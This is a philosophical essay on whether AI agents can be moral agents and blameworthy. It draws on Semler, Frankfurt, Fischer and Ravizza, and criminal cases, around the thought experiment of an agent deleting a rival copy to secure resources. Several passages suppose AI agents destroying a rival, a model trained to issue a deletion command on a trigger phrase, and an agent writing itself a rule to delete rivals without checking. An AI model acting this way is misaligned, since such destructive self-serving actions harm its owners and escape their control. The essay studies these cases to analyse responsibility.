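Purves and colleagues' second objection is that a machine can't act for the right reasons. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who, in their view, can't appreciate moral reasons. They find it disturbing to send him to kill people, even if he breaks no rules. They think the machine is in much the same position, because to take something as a reason, one must have an attitude like belief or at least hold a consideration in mind, and they deny that AI can do either. They allow that other considerations might outweigh this objection, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

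If the objection is right, the surviving program can't act for reasons, so, oddly, it can't have destroyed its rival for bad ones. An operator would then have grounds not to put such a program in charge of anything important, but nobody would have grounds to think it did wrong.

According to Semler, Rodogno's *Robots and the Limits of Morality* (2016) argues that nobody can use "morally wrong" correctly without understanding when certain emotions, such as guilt or indignation, are warranted. Rodogno compares the concept of wrongness to that of red. A blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequency of whatever she touches could say which things are red and make most of the inferences sighted people make. But she could not grasp why some colours seem cheerful and others calm, because those connections depend on what the colours look like. A machine without moral emotions would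 have a similar gap in its grasp of wrongness.

### Semler's four capacities

Semler imagines engineers who can build any capacity into a robot except consciousness, and asks whether the robot could be a moral agent. She uses a standard definition of a moral agent, unlike Floridi and Sanders, who weaken the requirements. She identifies four capacities that the definition requires: action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. She then argues that each can exist without consciousness.

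The standard theory of action says that an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that none of these has to be an experience. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. A teacher can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. Semler objects to theories that define desire by pleasure, because if getting what one desires causes the pleasure, the pleasure must be separate from the desire. An intention to raise an arm is more like a plan than a sensation.

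Her examples all involve conscious people, and an opponent could say that an unfelt belief counts as a belief only because its owner could bring it to mind. This is still one of her better arguments, because the opponent would have to explain why a state that does everything a belief does in producing an action must also be something its owner could consciously experience.

**Moral concepts.** For Semler, having a concept is roughly being able to use it accurately and appropriately. By this standard, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary, and someone with moral concepts should be able to tell a moral rule from a mere convention. The hardest case for her is pain, which people seem to know by having it. She replies that people also have a third-person concept of pain, which they use when thinking about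 someone else's. A being with only this concept could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes what they do and how, and that causing it is bad. This would be enough for the being to know its obligations.

Semler argues against Rodogno that the blind woman plainly has the concept of red, and can learn that blue calms people and even why. She also appeals to Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. According to Semler, everyone in the debate about Mary assumes that she has the concept of red before she leaves the room. That is too strong, because on one well-known view Mary acquires a new concept of red when she first sees it. But philosophers who hold this view normally allow that she already had another concept of red, which is all Semler's argument needs.

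Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts. The agent has to notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as counting for or against an act, and be able to change what it does because of them. She describes a man, Aleks, who could get home faster by a path on which he would injure a bystander. He might notice the bystander but not see the injury as a reason to go the other way. Or he might know that hurting people is wrong but be bad at noticing when they are hurt.

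She argues that none of the three parts has to involve feeling. People can read a description of a rights violation and recognise it as one without feeling anything. Feelings often help people notice what matters and act quickly, but they also mislead, and people sometimes have to decide against a strong feeling. If someone turned out to have made a long series of sensible moral decisions without being influenced by any feeling, nobody would conclude that they had been unresponsive to reasons.

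Véliz would reject the last step because, for her, a consideration that changes behaviour without mattering to the agent is only an input. Semler's account shows that the changes in behaviour don't require feeling, but not that "mattering" is just having the right effect on what the agent decides.

**Moral understanding.** An agent might weigh reasons correctly by following a rulebook that it doesn't understand. To say what more is needed, Semler borrows six abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, who proposed them in 2009 as an account of understanding why something is so. Suppose that deleting the rival would be wrong because it holds the only copy of a hospital's schedule. An agent that understands this can:

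1. follow somebody else's explanation of why the deletion would be wrong;
2. explain it in its own words;
3. conclude from the fact about the schedule that the deletion would be wrong, or probably wrong;
4. reach the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, such as one where the rival manages a pharmacy's orders;
5. give the right explanation when told only that the deletion would be wrong;
6. give the right explanation in the similar case too.

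These are abilities to reason and to apply concepts to new cases, and Semler thinks none of them involves experience. Current language models can do all six in writing, at least for a case as simple as this one. So either these models have some moral understanding, or the abilities have to involve more than producing suitable text, such as a connection between the explanation and what the agent then does. Semler does not claim that existing systems qualify.

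### Psychopaths, empathy and a little experience of pain

Psychopaths are the closest we have to a real test case. Elisa Aaltola, whose 2014 paper Semler discusses, distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what someone else feels, from affective empathy, which involves feeling some of it oneself. Psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, while autistic people, according to the research she relies on, show the reverse. Aaltola concludes that moral agency depends on affective empathy, which does require experience.

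Semler offers two other explanations. Psychopaths may be moral agents who understand morality well enough but behave badly because they lack motivation or choose not to comply. Or they may fall short of moral agency because they also have a wide range of problems with rational self-control. Véliz points to research in which psychopaths who tolerated more pain tended to be more callous, and suggests that psychopaths may be less sentient than other people.

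These explanations all fit the facts fairly well, but none can settle whether moral agency requires consciousness, because psychopaths are conscious. Research on psychopaths can show at most what happens when a person lacks certain feelings. A machine with excellent self-control and no interest in exploiting anyone, but no conscious experience, would be a quite different case, and no such machine is available to study.

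Véliz claims that a moral agent needs some acquaintance with pleasure and pain, but not experience of every kind. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler replies that such limited experience isn't enough to understand other kinds of suffering. Having been sad doesn't enable a person to understand depression, and a depressed friend might resent the suggestion that it does. People can understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without having any idea what its suffering is like. They need to know that it suffers, and perhaps how much.

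But Semler admits that everyone in these examples has felt something, and that her claim is to that extent speculative. A person who thinks about an octopus may not know what its pain is like, but knows from experience what it is for something to be bad to undergo. An agent that had never felt anything would have to take it on trust that experiences can be bad. It could still reason from this to new conclusions, explain them and act on them, which is more than following a rulebook. Semler asks her opponents to explain why that isn't enough, but they can fairly ask her to explain why it is, and this is probably the weakest point in her case.

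Semler's reply to the objection that only feelings move people to be good has a similar problem. She answers that most philosophers reject psychological egoism, the theory that people do everything for their own benefit or, in its hedonistic version, for their own pleasure. Kantians even hold that following the moral law should not depend on feelings. But Véliz can reject egoism too and still say that people must be able to feel in order to care about others. Semler's better answer is that a nonconscious agent could have desires, including the desire that others do well, and might even have fewer selfish ones because it gets no pleasure from satisfying them. This works only if a desire is whatever plays a certain part in producing action, which Véliz denies when she says that a robot has no desires.

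### What a zombie can do

The disagreement about desire is part of a broader one about whether moral agency requires consciousness. Neil Levy's *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014) contains a short argument against the requirement, which Madva sets out in steps. Zombies have no phenomenal consciousness but can do everything people can do. People can do whatever is sufficient for moral responsibility, such as deliberating and controlling themselves. So zombies can do it too, and phenomenal consciousness isn't necessary for moral responsibility.

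Madva thinks the second premise assumes what Levy has to prove. He draws on P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which explains responsibility through reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. If these attitudes are partly feelings, a zombie that shouts "I'll never forgive you" at the right moment still isn't resenting anyone, so there is something people do that it can't.

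Semler relies on zombies as well. She describes one that has harmed somebody, can explain why this was wrong and offers compensation, and she sees no reason to deny that it is responsible. A follower of Strawson will say that the zombie only seems to offer amends. Semler accepts that her argument will not move theories of responsibility centred on emotion, but claims at least to have shifted the burden of proof to those who think responsibility requires consciousness. Madva thinks his own side also rests on intuition in the end. Neither can offer an observation that would change the other's mind, since a zombie by definition behaves like a person.

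### Blaming something that feels nothing

Much of the appeal of requiring consciousness for moral agency comes from how foolish it seems to punish a machine. Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", because losing freedom is a punishment only to a being that values it. Madva finds it almost psychologically impossible to blame something wholeheartedly while certain that it can feel nothing in response. He would treat a proven zombie as something to manage, though he might still scold it if that improved its behaviour.

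The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes err, so a useful one should be able to interpret human expressions of blame and respond appropriately. This gives people a reason to express blame to a machine, but it doesn't show that the machine deserves blame. People have the same reason to mark a message as junk when a spam filter lets it through.

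Even if punishing the survivor would be pointless, it may have acted wrongly. If wrongdoing depends on whether reasons could have guided the agent, the survivor should be judged by what it was capable of before it deleted its rival, not by whether it can suffer afterwards. A man who commits a murder and then falls into a permanent coma will never feel ashamed of it, but he still did wrong and is to blame. Himma could rightly answer that the man was capable of shame when he acted. But that capacity must then matter for some reason other than making censure effective, and the likeliest reasons are again those about understanding and caring.

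Accountability in Watson's sense, which depends on whether a sanction would be fair, is a harder case. If the survivor feels nothing, it is hard to treat unfairly but equally hard to sanction, unless frustrating its goals counts as a burden. Semler grants that some practices, such as praise meant to make the agent happy, would be out of place. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025), she argues that even if nonconscious machines can be moral agents too, people have grounds for reserving certain decisions for human moral agents, partly because of how responsibility works.

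### The reasoning agent with and without the requirement

If moral agency requires consciousness and the reasoning agent has no experience, it did nothing wrong in destroying its rival, however well it explained beforehand why the deletion would be wrong. The outcome may still be bad, but any wrong would belong to the people who built or ran the agent. Nobody knows how to establish whether a language model has experience, so we couldn't tell whether the agent was guilty. Even evidence of experience wouldn't establish guilt, since consciousness would be only one of several conditions for moral agency. On Véliz's version, the agent would also have to be capable of pleasure and pain.

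If moral agency doesn't require consciousness, the reasoning agent is guilty only if it has Semler's four capacities. What it writes is only partial evidence of them, because the reasons it gives may not be what produced the attack. The coded and trained agents lack moral concepts, so their status doesn't change.

The requirement also affects what we can conclude about the victim, because the two agents run the same program. If only a conscious being can be a moral agent, and both copies are alike in this respect, then a guilty attacker has destroyed something that was conscious and probably a moral patient. Without the requirement, a guilty attacker might have destroyed something that felt nothing, and might have wronged only the people who owned it or relied on it. However, Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if it has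 no welfare, though he also notes plausible views on which nothing can be autonomous without being conscious. If he is right about autonomy, a program that governed itself well enough to be guilty of destroying its copy might have wronged the copy as well.

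## What separates a reflex from an action in people

Both sides in the dispute over consciousness agree that a moral agent must be able to act on reasons. People can do this, but they also blink, flinch and sneeze, so human behaviour is a good place to look for the difference between an action and a reflex. Much of what people do is neither deliberate nor a reflex, so the survivor's attack may have been neither a moral action nor a reflex.

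Di Nucci, in *Mind Out of Action*, gives changing gear and pulling a trigger as examples of automatic actions. A soldier who shoots without thinking has done something quite different from twitching. Peter Carruthers, in *Which actions?*, adds habits, the fine movements of skilled work, running from a sudden threat, and the very fast responses common in sport. A professional tennis player may start to return a serve before consciously seeing where it is going. Afterwards he may say that he saw top-spin and decided to play down the line, but Carruthers thinks this would be false because the player made no such decision.

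Carruthers concludes that nobody performs these actions for reasons, meaning that the actions don't result from a decision based on beliefs and desires. But the player's return still depends on his goals, though less directly. If he had walked onto the court intending to lose, he would probably have hit the ball differently, whereas a doctor's tap makes the leg kick regardless of what the patient wants. Philosophers have proposed several ways to make this difference precise.

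### Causes and control

The lecture notes *Philosophical Theories of Action* use an example to show that nothing in a movement itself makes it an action. Someone trips and falls downstairs. Buster notices how much sympathy this attracts and throws himself down the same stairs, skillfully enough that it looks like another accident.

In 1963, Donald Davidson proposed an early form of the causal theory that Semler relies on. He held that the desire and belief that cause an intentional movement must also make sense of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates this with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. Larry might also want a cream soda and know that Gus sells it. Both desires would make sense of the trip, but he went only for the haircut. Davidson argued that the real reason is the one that caused the trip. A language-model agent raises the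 same problem if its text mentions both that power is short and that its rival is faulty. Either could justify a deletion, but that doesn't establish which of them, if either, caused it.

Davidson also allowed that people can do things they don't intend. If a man spills his cup on purpose, thinking it contains tea when it contains coffee, spilling the coffee is his action but isn't intentional. If somebody jogs his hand, the spill isn't his action at all. By the same reasoning, an agent that deletes a folder to free space, with no information that its rival is stored there, has destroyed its rival unintentionally.

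Defining actions by their causes is difficult because the right desire and belief can cause the right movement in the wrong way. Davidson himself gave the best-known example, in which a climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that he would be if he loosened his grip. This thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief cause the movement that satisfies the desire, but he doesn't drop the man on purpose, and arguably he doesn't act at all.

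Something similar could happen to a program. Suppose an agent writes page after page about wanting its rival gone, and the text uses up so much of their shared memory that the operating system shuts the rival down. The writing caused the outcome it described, but the agent didn't carry out an attack.

Some philosophers try to repair Davidson's account by requiring the movement to be sensitive to information about what needs doing. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and the thought of letting go unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. They would have loosened in the same way if the rope had been stickier, or if he had learned that a safety latch was holding it, whereas a man dropping his partner on purpose would have adjusted his movements.

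In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action if the person is guiding it while it happens, regardless of what caused it. He described a driver coasting downhill who is satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls. The driver is still guiding the car, because he is ready and able to intervene. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) treats this readiness as a passive kind of control, which avoids defining action in terms of another action. Di Nucci also observes that the climber's case seems puzzling only because the climber has lost control of his hands, which suggests that our ordinary idea of action includes control. He adds that this intuition doesn't prove that control belongs in the correct theory.

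Guidance doesn't require much of a mind. Frankfurt's example was a spider directing its own legs as it walks across a table. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* raises the possibility that spiders have intentions. If they do, the example doesn't show that there can be action without intention, but people still don't blame spiders for where they walk.

Frankfurt also recognised that some self-correcting movements happen in a person without the person guiding them. The eye's machinery, for example, accurately widens the pupils in the dark and narrows them in the light. For a movement to be an action, the agent has to be what corrects it, and Frankfurt's account is least clear about what that involves. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds the later theories built on his account problematic, and recommends his other suggestion, that actions and mere movements are different in kind from the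 start.

Dwarf fails this test because it makes no corrections. A trained agent in Gathering has to line up with a moving rival, so its attacks probably involve some guidance, which makes them more like the spider's movements than a knee jerk. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* distinguishes goal-directed activity like the spider's from intentional action, and both from the autonomous acts of self-conscious agents. An attack can therefore be more than a reflex without coming close to deserving blame.

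### The wasp that is supposed to have no choice

The digger wasp *Sphex* is philosophers' usual example of an animal that seems to act sensibly but is following a fixed routine. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow to feed her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check the nest, and comes out to drag the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again. In the usual version of the story, she did this forty times in a row without ever pulling the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless competence, and Dennett used the story for decades, partly to express the fear that people are sphexish too.

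*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre reported forty repetitions, but he also reported that at another colony, after two or three attempts, a wasp seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in, and that her neighbours sooner or later did the same. George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the experiment on an American wasp, which gave up the routine after four removals on each of two days and after seven on another. A popular science book of 1931 included both Fabre's forty repetitions and the Peckhams' result. The engineer Dean Wooldridge cited that book but left out the Peckhams' result when he retold the story in 1963, and cognitive scientists picked up his version.

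The best data in Keijzer's history come from Jane Brockmann, who tested 31 wasps in the 1980s by moving each one's prey to as many as fifteen places. Twelve wasps repeated the check every time. Ten broke out of the routine, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was probably useful, because prey that a wasp pulls in backwards can easily get stuck. Walter Teschner noticed that some wasps use the trip inside to turn round.

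The wasp's routine is therefore neither a pure reflex nor very flexible. The history of the anecdote also shows that a single striking disturbance can easily mislead an observer. If a program attacks its rival forty times while an experimenter changes one detail, the program may be rigid, or the detail may be irrelevant to its goal. A program that changes course once hasn't shown much understanding either. Keijzer suggests that the anecdote survives partly because people automatically sort things into agents and non-agents, and the wasp seems to be a non-agent that had passed for an agent. People may sort software just as quickly.

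### Acting for a moral reason without deciding to

The wasp raises doubts about whether routine is always mindless. Nomy Arpaly challenges a related assumption in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), arguing that people can act for moral reasons without deliberating, and even against the conclusion they reach when they do.

Her central example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that slaves are property, so he thinks that helping Jim is theft and resolves to turn him in. But when two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck finds he can't do it. He says the man is white, and afterwards thinks badly of himself for being weak.

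On Arpaly's reading, Huck deserves credit for helping Jim because he does the right thing for the right reason. The time he has spent with Jim has taught him to see Jim as a person like himself, and this stops him from giving Jim up, although he couldn't put it into words and his stated principles contradict it. Helping Jim is right for the same reason, that he is a person. Arpaly therefore rejects the view that Huck merely had a soft heart and that his kindness was a lucky accident. If he had kept quiet because he was afraid of the men, he would have done the same thing but would not have deserved credit.

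Arpaly's account of Huck is persuasive. On her view, an agent's reasons are the considerations that actually move it, which may conflict with its deliberation. This undermines the assumption that the reasoning version of a machine must be closest to moral agency because it writes out its reasons. A language-model agent might conclude in writing that it should delete its rival, and then offer to share. That would resemble Huck's case if something about the rival's situation had changed the agent's course, but not if the software had simply drawn an unlikely token.

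The opposing view is that people are responsible only for what they endorse, or could endorse, on reflection. Frankfurt also held a version of this. Guidance was his account of action in general, but he thought that acting freely, in the fullest sense, involves acting on a desire one identifies with. He gave the example of an addict who hates his addiction. The addict takes the drug because he wants it, but he also wants not to be moved by that desire, and when he is, he is in a sense a bystander to his own behaviour. Christine Korsgaard gave reflection a larger role in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argued that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, and that it gives them a reason to act only if they endorse it on reflection.

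A requirement of reflective endorsement explains why compulsion excuses people, but it explains less well why we blame them for ordinary carelessness and bad temper. A man who snaps at a waiter may never endorse his rudeness, but the waiter is entitled to resent it. Supporters can reasonably reply that the man could have reflected and didn't. However, this reply requires only the capacity to reflect, so an act can be blameworthy even though no reflection preceded it. It also doesn't help with Huck, who did reflect and reached the wrong moral conclusion.

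Carruthers takes a middle position that seems about right. Extended reflection draws on more of a person's beliefs and values, so it makes sense to hold people especially responsible for what they do after it. But he thinks spontaneous acts are just as much the person's own.

In the example, this means the trained agent's lack of deliberation doesn't clear it of blame. If Arpaly is right, the agent's problem is that it responds to nothing about its rival except the rival's effect on its supply of apples.

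### A test for responsiveness to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed a theory of guidance control, their term for the control that responsibility requires. The theory provides a test that applies equally to deliberate and automatic acts. Di Nucci suggests that Frankfurt's idea of guidance could develop in this direction.

The test concerns the mechanism that actually produced the act, meaning the process, such as deliberation or habit, that led to it. Hold that mechanism fixed and imagine changes in the circumstances. The agent had guidance control if the act came from a mechanism that meets these conditions:

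- **Receptivity:** it would recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, and some of those reasons are moral.
- **Reactivity:** in at least one possible case where there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would do otherwise for that reason.
- **Ownership:** the mechanism is the agent's own.

They look at the mechanism, not at whether the agent could have avoided the result, because of another of Frankfurt's arguments. Suppose an operator has secretly installed a second program that will delete the rival if the survivor hesitates. The survivor deletes the rival without hesitating, so the second program does nothing. The rival would have been deleted anyway, but that seems irrelevant to whether the survivor is to blame, since the second program had no effect on what the survivor did.

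The pattern of responses to reasons has to be intelligible, which rules out a mechanism that responds at random. If an agent would hold back to protect a hospital with 500 beds but not one with 501, it hasn't understood why hospitals matter.

Fischer and Ravizza require regular receptivity to reasons but a reaction to only one, because they wanted weak-willed people to count as responsible. A thief may see that he shouldn't steal and do it anyway, and he would be excused if responsibility required him to act on every good reason he recognised. Fischer and Ravizza argued that a mechanism able to react to one sufficient reason has the general capacity to react to others. Alfred Mele objected that a man might be so afraid of leaving home that he would miss his daughter's wedding next door, but would run out if the house caught fire. He meets the one-reaction requirement, yet blaming him for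 missing the wedding seems harsh. Fischer and Ravizza might reply that the fire would trigger a different mechanism, such as panic, but they would then need a way to tell when one mechanism has replaced another.

The table applies the test to the three versions of the example, using changes that should each give the attacker a reason to stop.

| Change of circumstance | Coded agent | Trained agent | Reasoning agent |
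|---|---|---|---|
| There is now enough power for both | Still attacks | May attack less, if its training included times of plenty | Can read about it; stopping would show only that it attacks for gain |
| The owner forbids the attack | Still attacks | Has no input that carries the order | Can read the order; stopping might be obedience or respect for the owner |
| The rival surrenders | Still attacks | Can't register a surrender, though it may miss a rival that retreats | Can read the surrender; a fair test needs the rival to go on using power |
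| The attack would harm a bystander | Still attacks | Holds back only if such harm cost it reward in training | Can read the warning; stopping at some cost to itself is the best sign of a moral reason |

The coded agent fails. It would pass all four checks if its programmer added an exception for each row, but those exceptions would reflect the programmer's grasp of reasons rather than the agent's.

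A deaf man who misses a spoken warning can still be sensitive to reasons, because he will understand at once why it matters if someone tells him in writing. The trained Gathering agent can't hear its owner's order either, but if researchers gave it a new input for orders, the input would at first mean nothing to it. They would have to train it again, which would change the mechanism that the test holds fixed. One could count the learning process as part of the mechanism, in which case the agent does respond to new reasons over millions of steps. But it would respond only as they affected its reward, so it would not be receptive to moral reasons in particular.

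For the reasoning agent the answers depend on what it does, and researchers have begun to measure how models change their behaviour under changes like these. The test needs some care, though, when applied to a system that acts partly by chance. Suppose that the owner's order has no effect whatever on the agent in the earlier calculation, which attacked 73 percent of the time. In ten runs, the probability that it spares the rival at least once is still

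$$1 - 0.73^{10} \approx 0.96$$

A single case in which the agent doesn't attack is therefore not evidence of reactivity. Researchers must compare how often it attacks with and without a reason not to, over many runs. They must also vary the wording, to check that the agent is responding to the prohibition and not just to the word "forbidden".

The earlier calculation also roughly illustrates the difference between receptivity and reactivity. Suppose that news of a bystander narrows the gap between the scores for "attack" and "share" from 1 to 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the attack rate falls from 73 to 62 percent. At a temperature close to zero, the agent attacks practically every time in both cases, and an observer who saw only its behaviour would conclude that the bystander made no difference. The news still narrowed the gap inside the network, but not enough to change the choice. The agent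 is a little like the thief who sees the reason not to steal and steals anyway. However, the narrower gap shows only that the information had an effect, and it would take much more evidence to show that the agent recognised a moral reason.

The reasoning agent might fail the ownership condition even if it met all the others. For Fischer and Ravizza, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They come to believe that their choices affect the world, accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for what they do, and base both beliefs on appropriate evidence. Children normally do this as they grow up. A language model can write that it accepts responsibility, but its developers may have trained it to write that.

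### Reflexes and habits in criminal law

Courts have had to distinguish reflexes from actions, often with someone's freedom at stake. Their rules apply to the example only by analogy. The *Model Penal Code*, a template the American Law Institute drafted for state legislatures, covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations, and defines an act as a bodily movement.

Under section 2.01 of the Model Penal Code, a person is guilty of an offence only if their liability rests on conduct that includes a voluntary act, or on failing to do something they were physically able to do. Voluntary acts exclude reflexes, convulsions, movements during unconsciousness or sleep, conduct under hypnosis, and any other movement that isn't "a product of the effort or determination of the actor, either conscious or habitual". The words "or habitual" mean that acting out of habit can still be voluntary. A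 driver who turns towards home out of habit and hits a cyclist can't claim that the turn was involuntary. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-201* (1972), which explains a provision with almost the same wording, treats effort and determination as the main sign that an act is voluntary.

A movement needs little thought behind it to count as voluntary. The legal reference entry *Voluntary Act* gives the example of someone who slips on a mountain trail and grabs a bystander's arm. It counts the grab as voluntary, unlike a knee jerk, because the person's mind quickly took in the situation and directed a response. The grab is aimed at something that would stop the fall, though many people would call it a reflex. According to the entry, even an impulse can be voluntary if the person is capable of restraint.

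For most offences, the prosecution must show that the defendant acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, as well as voluntarily. In the example, passing the voluntary-act test would establish that the survivor did something, but not whether it did wrong or is to blame.

The complexity of an act doesn't prove that it was voluntary. In *McClain v. State*, a 1997 Indiana case, a man who had fought with police argued that lack of sleep had made his violence automatic. The prosecution answered that a fight can't be involuntary because it is neither a convulsion nor a reflex. But the Model Penal Code also lists movements during sleep as involuntary, and sleepwalkers can do quite complicated things.

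### The veteran's conditioned response

The human case closest to that of a trained machine is probably Claude Utter's. Utter, who had been a combat infantryman in the Second World War, stabbed his son to death in the apartment they shared in Washington State. He had been drinking wine and whiskey since that morning, and said he remembered nothing between drinking with a friend and finding himself in jail. Somebody heard the son say "Dad, don't" shortly before the son stumbled into the hallway and collapsed. The prosecution charged Utter with second-degree murder, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter.

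At trial, Utter offered evidence of a "conditioned response", which a psychiatrist defined as a pattern of activity so rapid and uniform that it is automatic in response to a certain stimulus. Utter testified that because of his training and experience in jungle warfare, he had twice in the 1950s reacted violently to people who came up behind him unexpectedly. The judge took this for a plea of irresistible impulse, a kind of insanity defence that Washington didn't accept, and told the jury to ignore the evidence.

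Utter appealed. In *State v. Utter* (1971), Judge Farris held for the Court of Appeals that the trial judge had misunderstood the argument. Utter was claiming that he hadn't committed an act at all, rather than that a disordered mind had made him do it. He argued that he therefore hadn't committed homicide, which the law defined as killing by somebody's act, procurement or omission. Farris accepted this as a possible defence. He wrote that an "act" in law means a voluntary act, and that what someone does while unconscious is "merely a physical event or occurrence". If successful, this defence would clear the defendant completely, unlike a verdict of insanity. A Washington court repeated his words in *State v. Welsh* (1973), which concerned seizures.

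Utter still lost, because a jury could consider the defence only if substantial evidence supported it, and nobody could say what had happened in the room. His theory required a stimulus, such as the son approaching from behind, and the jury could only have guessed whether there was one. Farris added that unconsciousness isn't a complete defence if the defendant brought it on himself with drink or drugs. Utter's drinking was still evidence that he lacked the intent needed for murder, but manslaughter didn't require that intent, so Farris upheld the conviction.

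A weakness of the Farris opinion is that it treats a conditioned response and unconsciousness as the same, although a person can have a conditioned response while conscious. A soldier might be fully aware of spinning round and striking, yet unable to stop himself. His natural excuse would be that he could not control the movement, and that excuse does not depend on whether he was conscious. This matters for machines because one that has never been conscious could still control what it does in Frankfurt's sense, yet a rule based only on consciousness would put all its behaviour in the same class as a seizure.

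### How far training in a soldier resembles training in a machine

Leibo and colleagues' agents learn in a broadly similar way to a soldier in jungle training. Both repeat a response until it comes quickly, and neither chooses the training conditions. So if the law might excuse Utter's conditioned response, the trained agent may seem to deserve the same excuse.

Utter's excuse depends on a contrast between his trained response and the rest of him. He had a life with his son, and presumably reasons of every kind not to kill him, and he claimed that the response bypassed them all. A Gathering agent's policy decides all of its behaviour, so there is nothing else in the agent for the policy to bypass, and Utter's excuse can't apply. The agent doesn't need an excuse, though, because nothing in it could ever have recognised a moral reason against firing.

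A language model could come closer to Utter's position. Suppose a model responds sensibly to reasons in most situations, but part of its training has caused it to issue a deletion command whenever one phrase appears, whatever else the text contains. That response would be isolated from the model's other dispositions, as Utter said his was from his. If the model were a moral agent at all, there would be a fair case that this deletion wasn't really its act. An attack that varied with the stakes and the owner's wishes would be harder to excuse.

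Investigators would also have better evidence than Utter's jury did. The main obstacle in his case was that nobody could put him back in the room with his son to see what set him off. Investigators can often give a copy of a model the same text many times, removing one sentence at a time, to find out whether a particular stimulus triggers the attack. A court might still not accept such a reconstruction.

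### Blame that rests on an earlier choice

A person can sometimes be blamed for harm caused by a true reflex, because of an earlier choice. A driver who has a seizure at the wheel isn't in control of the car when it leaves the road, but he may have been in control when he decided to drive. In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court held that a driver who knew he was prone to seizures, and whose car killed four children while he was having one, could be criminally responsible. The Model Penal Code allows this, because it requires only that the conduct *include* a voluntary act. Farris's remark about drink follows similar reasoning.

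Philosophers call this tracing. Someone can be to blame for an event they couldn't control if it resulted from an earlier choice they could control, and if they could reasonably have foreseen something of the kind. A man who has his first seizure on the motorway did nothing wrong by driving, because he had no reason to expect one.

Manuel Vargas, in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), pointed out that the condition is often hard to meet. He imagined Jeff, who at fifteen deliberately makes himself obnoxious because he thinks it will make him popular. Years later, as a manager, Jeff is cruel to the employees he dismisses, and the cruelty comes naturally to him. Most people blame him. But at fifteen he couldn't have foreseen laying people off, so his choice then seems a poor basis for the blame. Perhaps Jeff is to blame because he could still respond to his employees' distress when he dismisses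 them, in which case tracing isn't needed.

Tracing responsibility for the coded agent's act leads directly to the programmer who wrote the rule or the operator who released the agent. For the trained agent, it leads to the people who chose the reward. How much they are to blame depends partly on whether they could have foreseen that scarcity would make their agents aggressive, which became easier after Leibo and colleagues published their results. Tracing doesn't lead back to an earlier choice by either agent, because neither chose how it would be made.

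An agent that keeps notes might be different. Suppose that on Monday it considers how to deal with rivals and writes itself an instruction to delete any it meets immediately, without checking first. On Tuesday it meets one, reads the instruction and deletes it at once. On its own, Tuesday's deletion is as unreflective as Reaper's. But the agent wrote the rule after deliberating, and it foresaw exactly this result. If it could respond to moral reasons on Monday, the fact that it acted automatically on Tuesday doesn't excuse it.

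## Whether being designed excuses the agent

Neither agent in the example chose its own program. The survivor's makers chose its program, or the training that produced it, so they may seem to deserve any blame. Hakli and Mäkelä defend a strong version of this view in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. They think that even if engineers could give a robot every capacity a moral agent needs, the robot wouldn't be responsible for anything, because other agents would have engineered its character, much as a brainwasher engineers a victim's.

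One reply is that humans don't choose their genes or parents either, so if having an unchosen character excuses an agent, it excuses everyone. Defenders of Hakli and Mäkelä's view therefore need to show how design differs from the ordinary ways people become who they are. Philosophers of free will have long argued about a similar difference, mostly through thought experiments about two imaginary men called Ernie and Plum.

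### Ernie and Professor Plum

In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Alfred Mele describes a man called Ernie who lives in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years' time. She knows the laws and the exact state of the world, so she works out which arrangement of atoms will bring the event about and assembles them into a zygote in a woman's body. The zygote grows into Ernie, a thoughtful man with excellent self-control. Thirty years later he weighs his options, judges that a certain act is best, and performs it, which causes the event Diana wanted.

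*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* compares Ernie with Bernie, who is just like him except that his zygote came about in the ordinary way. Many people think that Ernie is less responsible than Bernie, or not responsible at all. The zygote argument uses this intuition against compatibilism:

1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not morally responsible for anything he does.
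2. As far as responsibility is concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie came to exist and the way anyone comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is morally responsible for anything.

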